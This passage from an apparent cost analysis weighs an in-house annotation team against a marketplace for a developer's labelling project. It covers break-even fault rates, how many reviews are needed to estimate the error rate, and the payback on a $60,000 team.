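| Both of the previous two changes | $584,000 | $480,000 | Marketplace, by $104,000 |

The deciding assumption is the gap in error rates between the in-house team and the marketplace. The hourly price can also change the answer, but the developer can get a quote for it, and the developer chooses the review share itself. A higher cost per fault makes the choice more important, but if the two pools are equally accurate, the marketplace is the better choice at any cost per fault. At $1,000 per fault, the in-house team is worth having only if more than about 13.7% of the marketplace's sets are faulty before review.

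The 8% and 15% are guesses, and the studies of crowds and annotation companies can't provide better figures because they didn't involve specialists. But the developer could start with the marketplace and estimate the fault rate from the reviews it is already paying for. Since reviewers find 70% of faults, they would report 5.6% of sets as faulty if the true rate were 8%, and 10.5% if it were 15%. Telling those two rates apart, with a 5% chance of error in each direction, takes about 320 reviews.

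The developer would have its answer after about a third of the project if it reviewed every set at the beginning and fewer later. Even if the rate turned out to be 15%, the developer should finish the order with the marketplace. An in-house team costs $60,000 to build and would save about $59 per set, so the developer would need more than 1,000 further sets to recover the cost.
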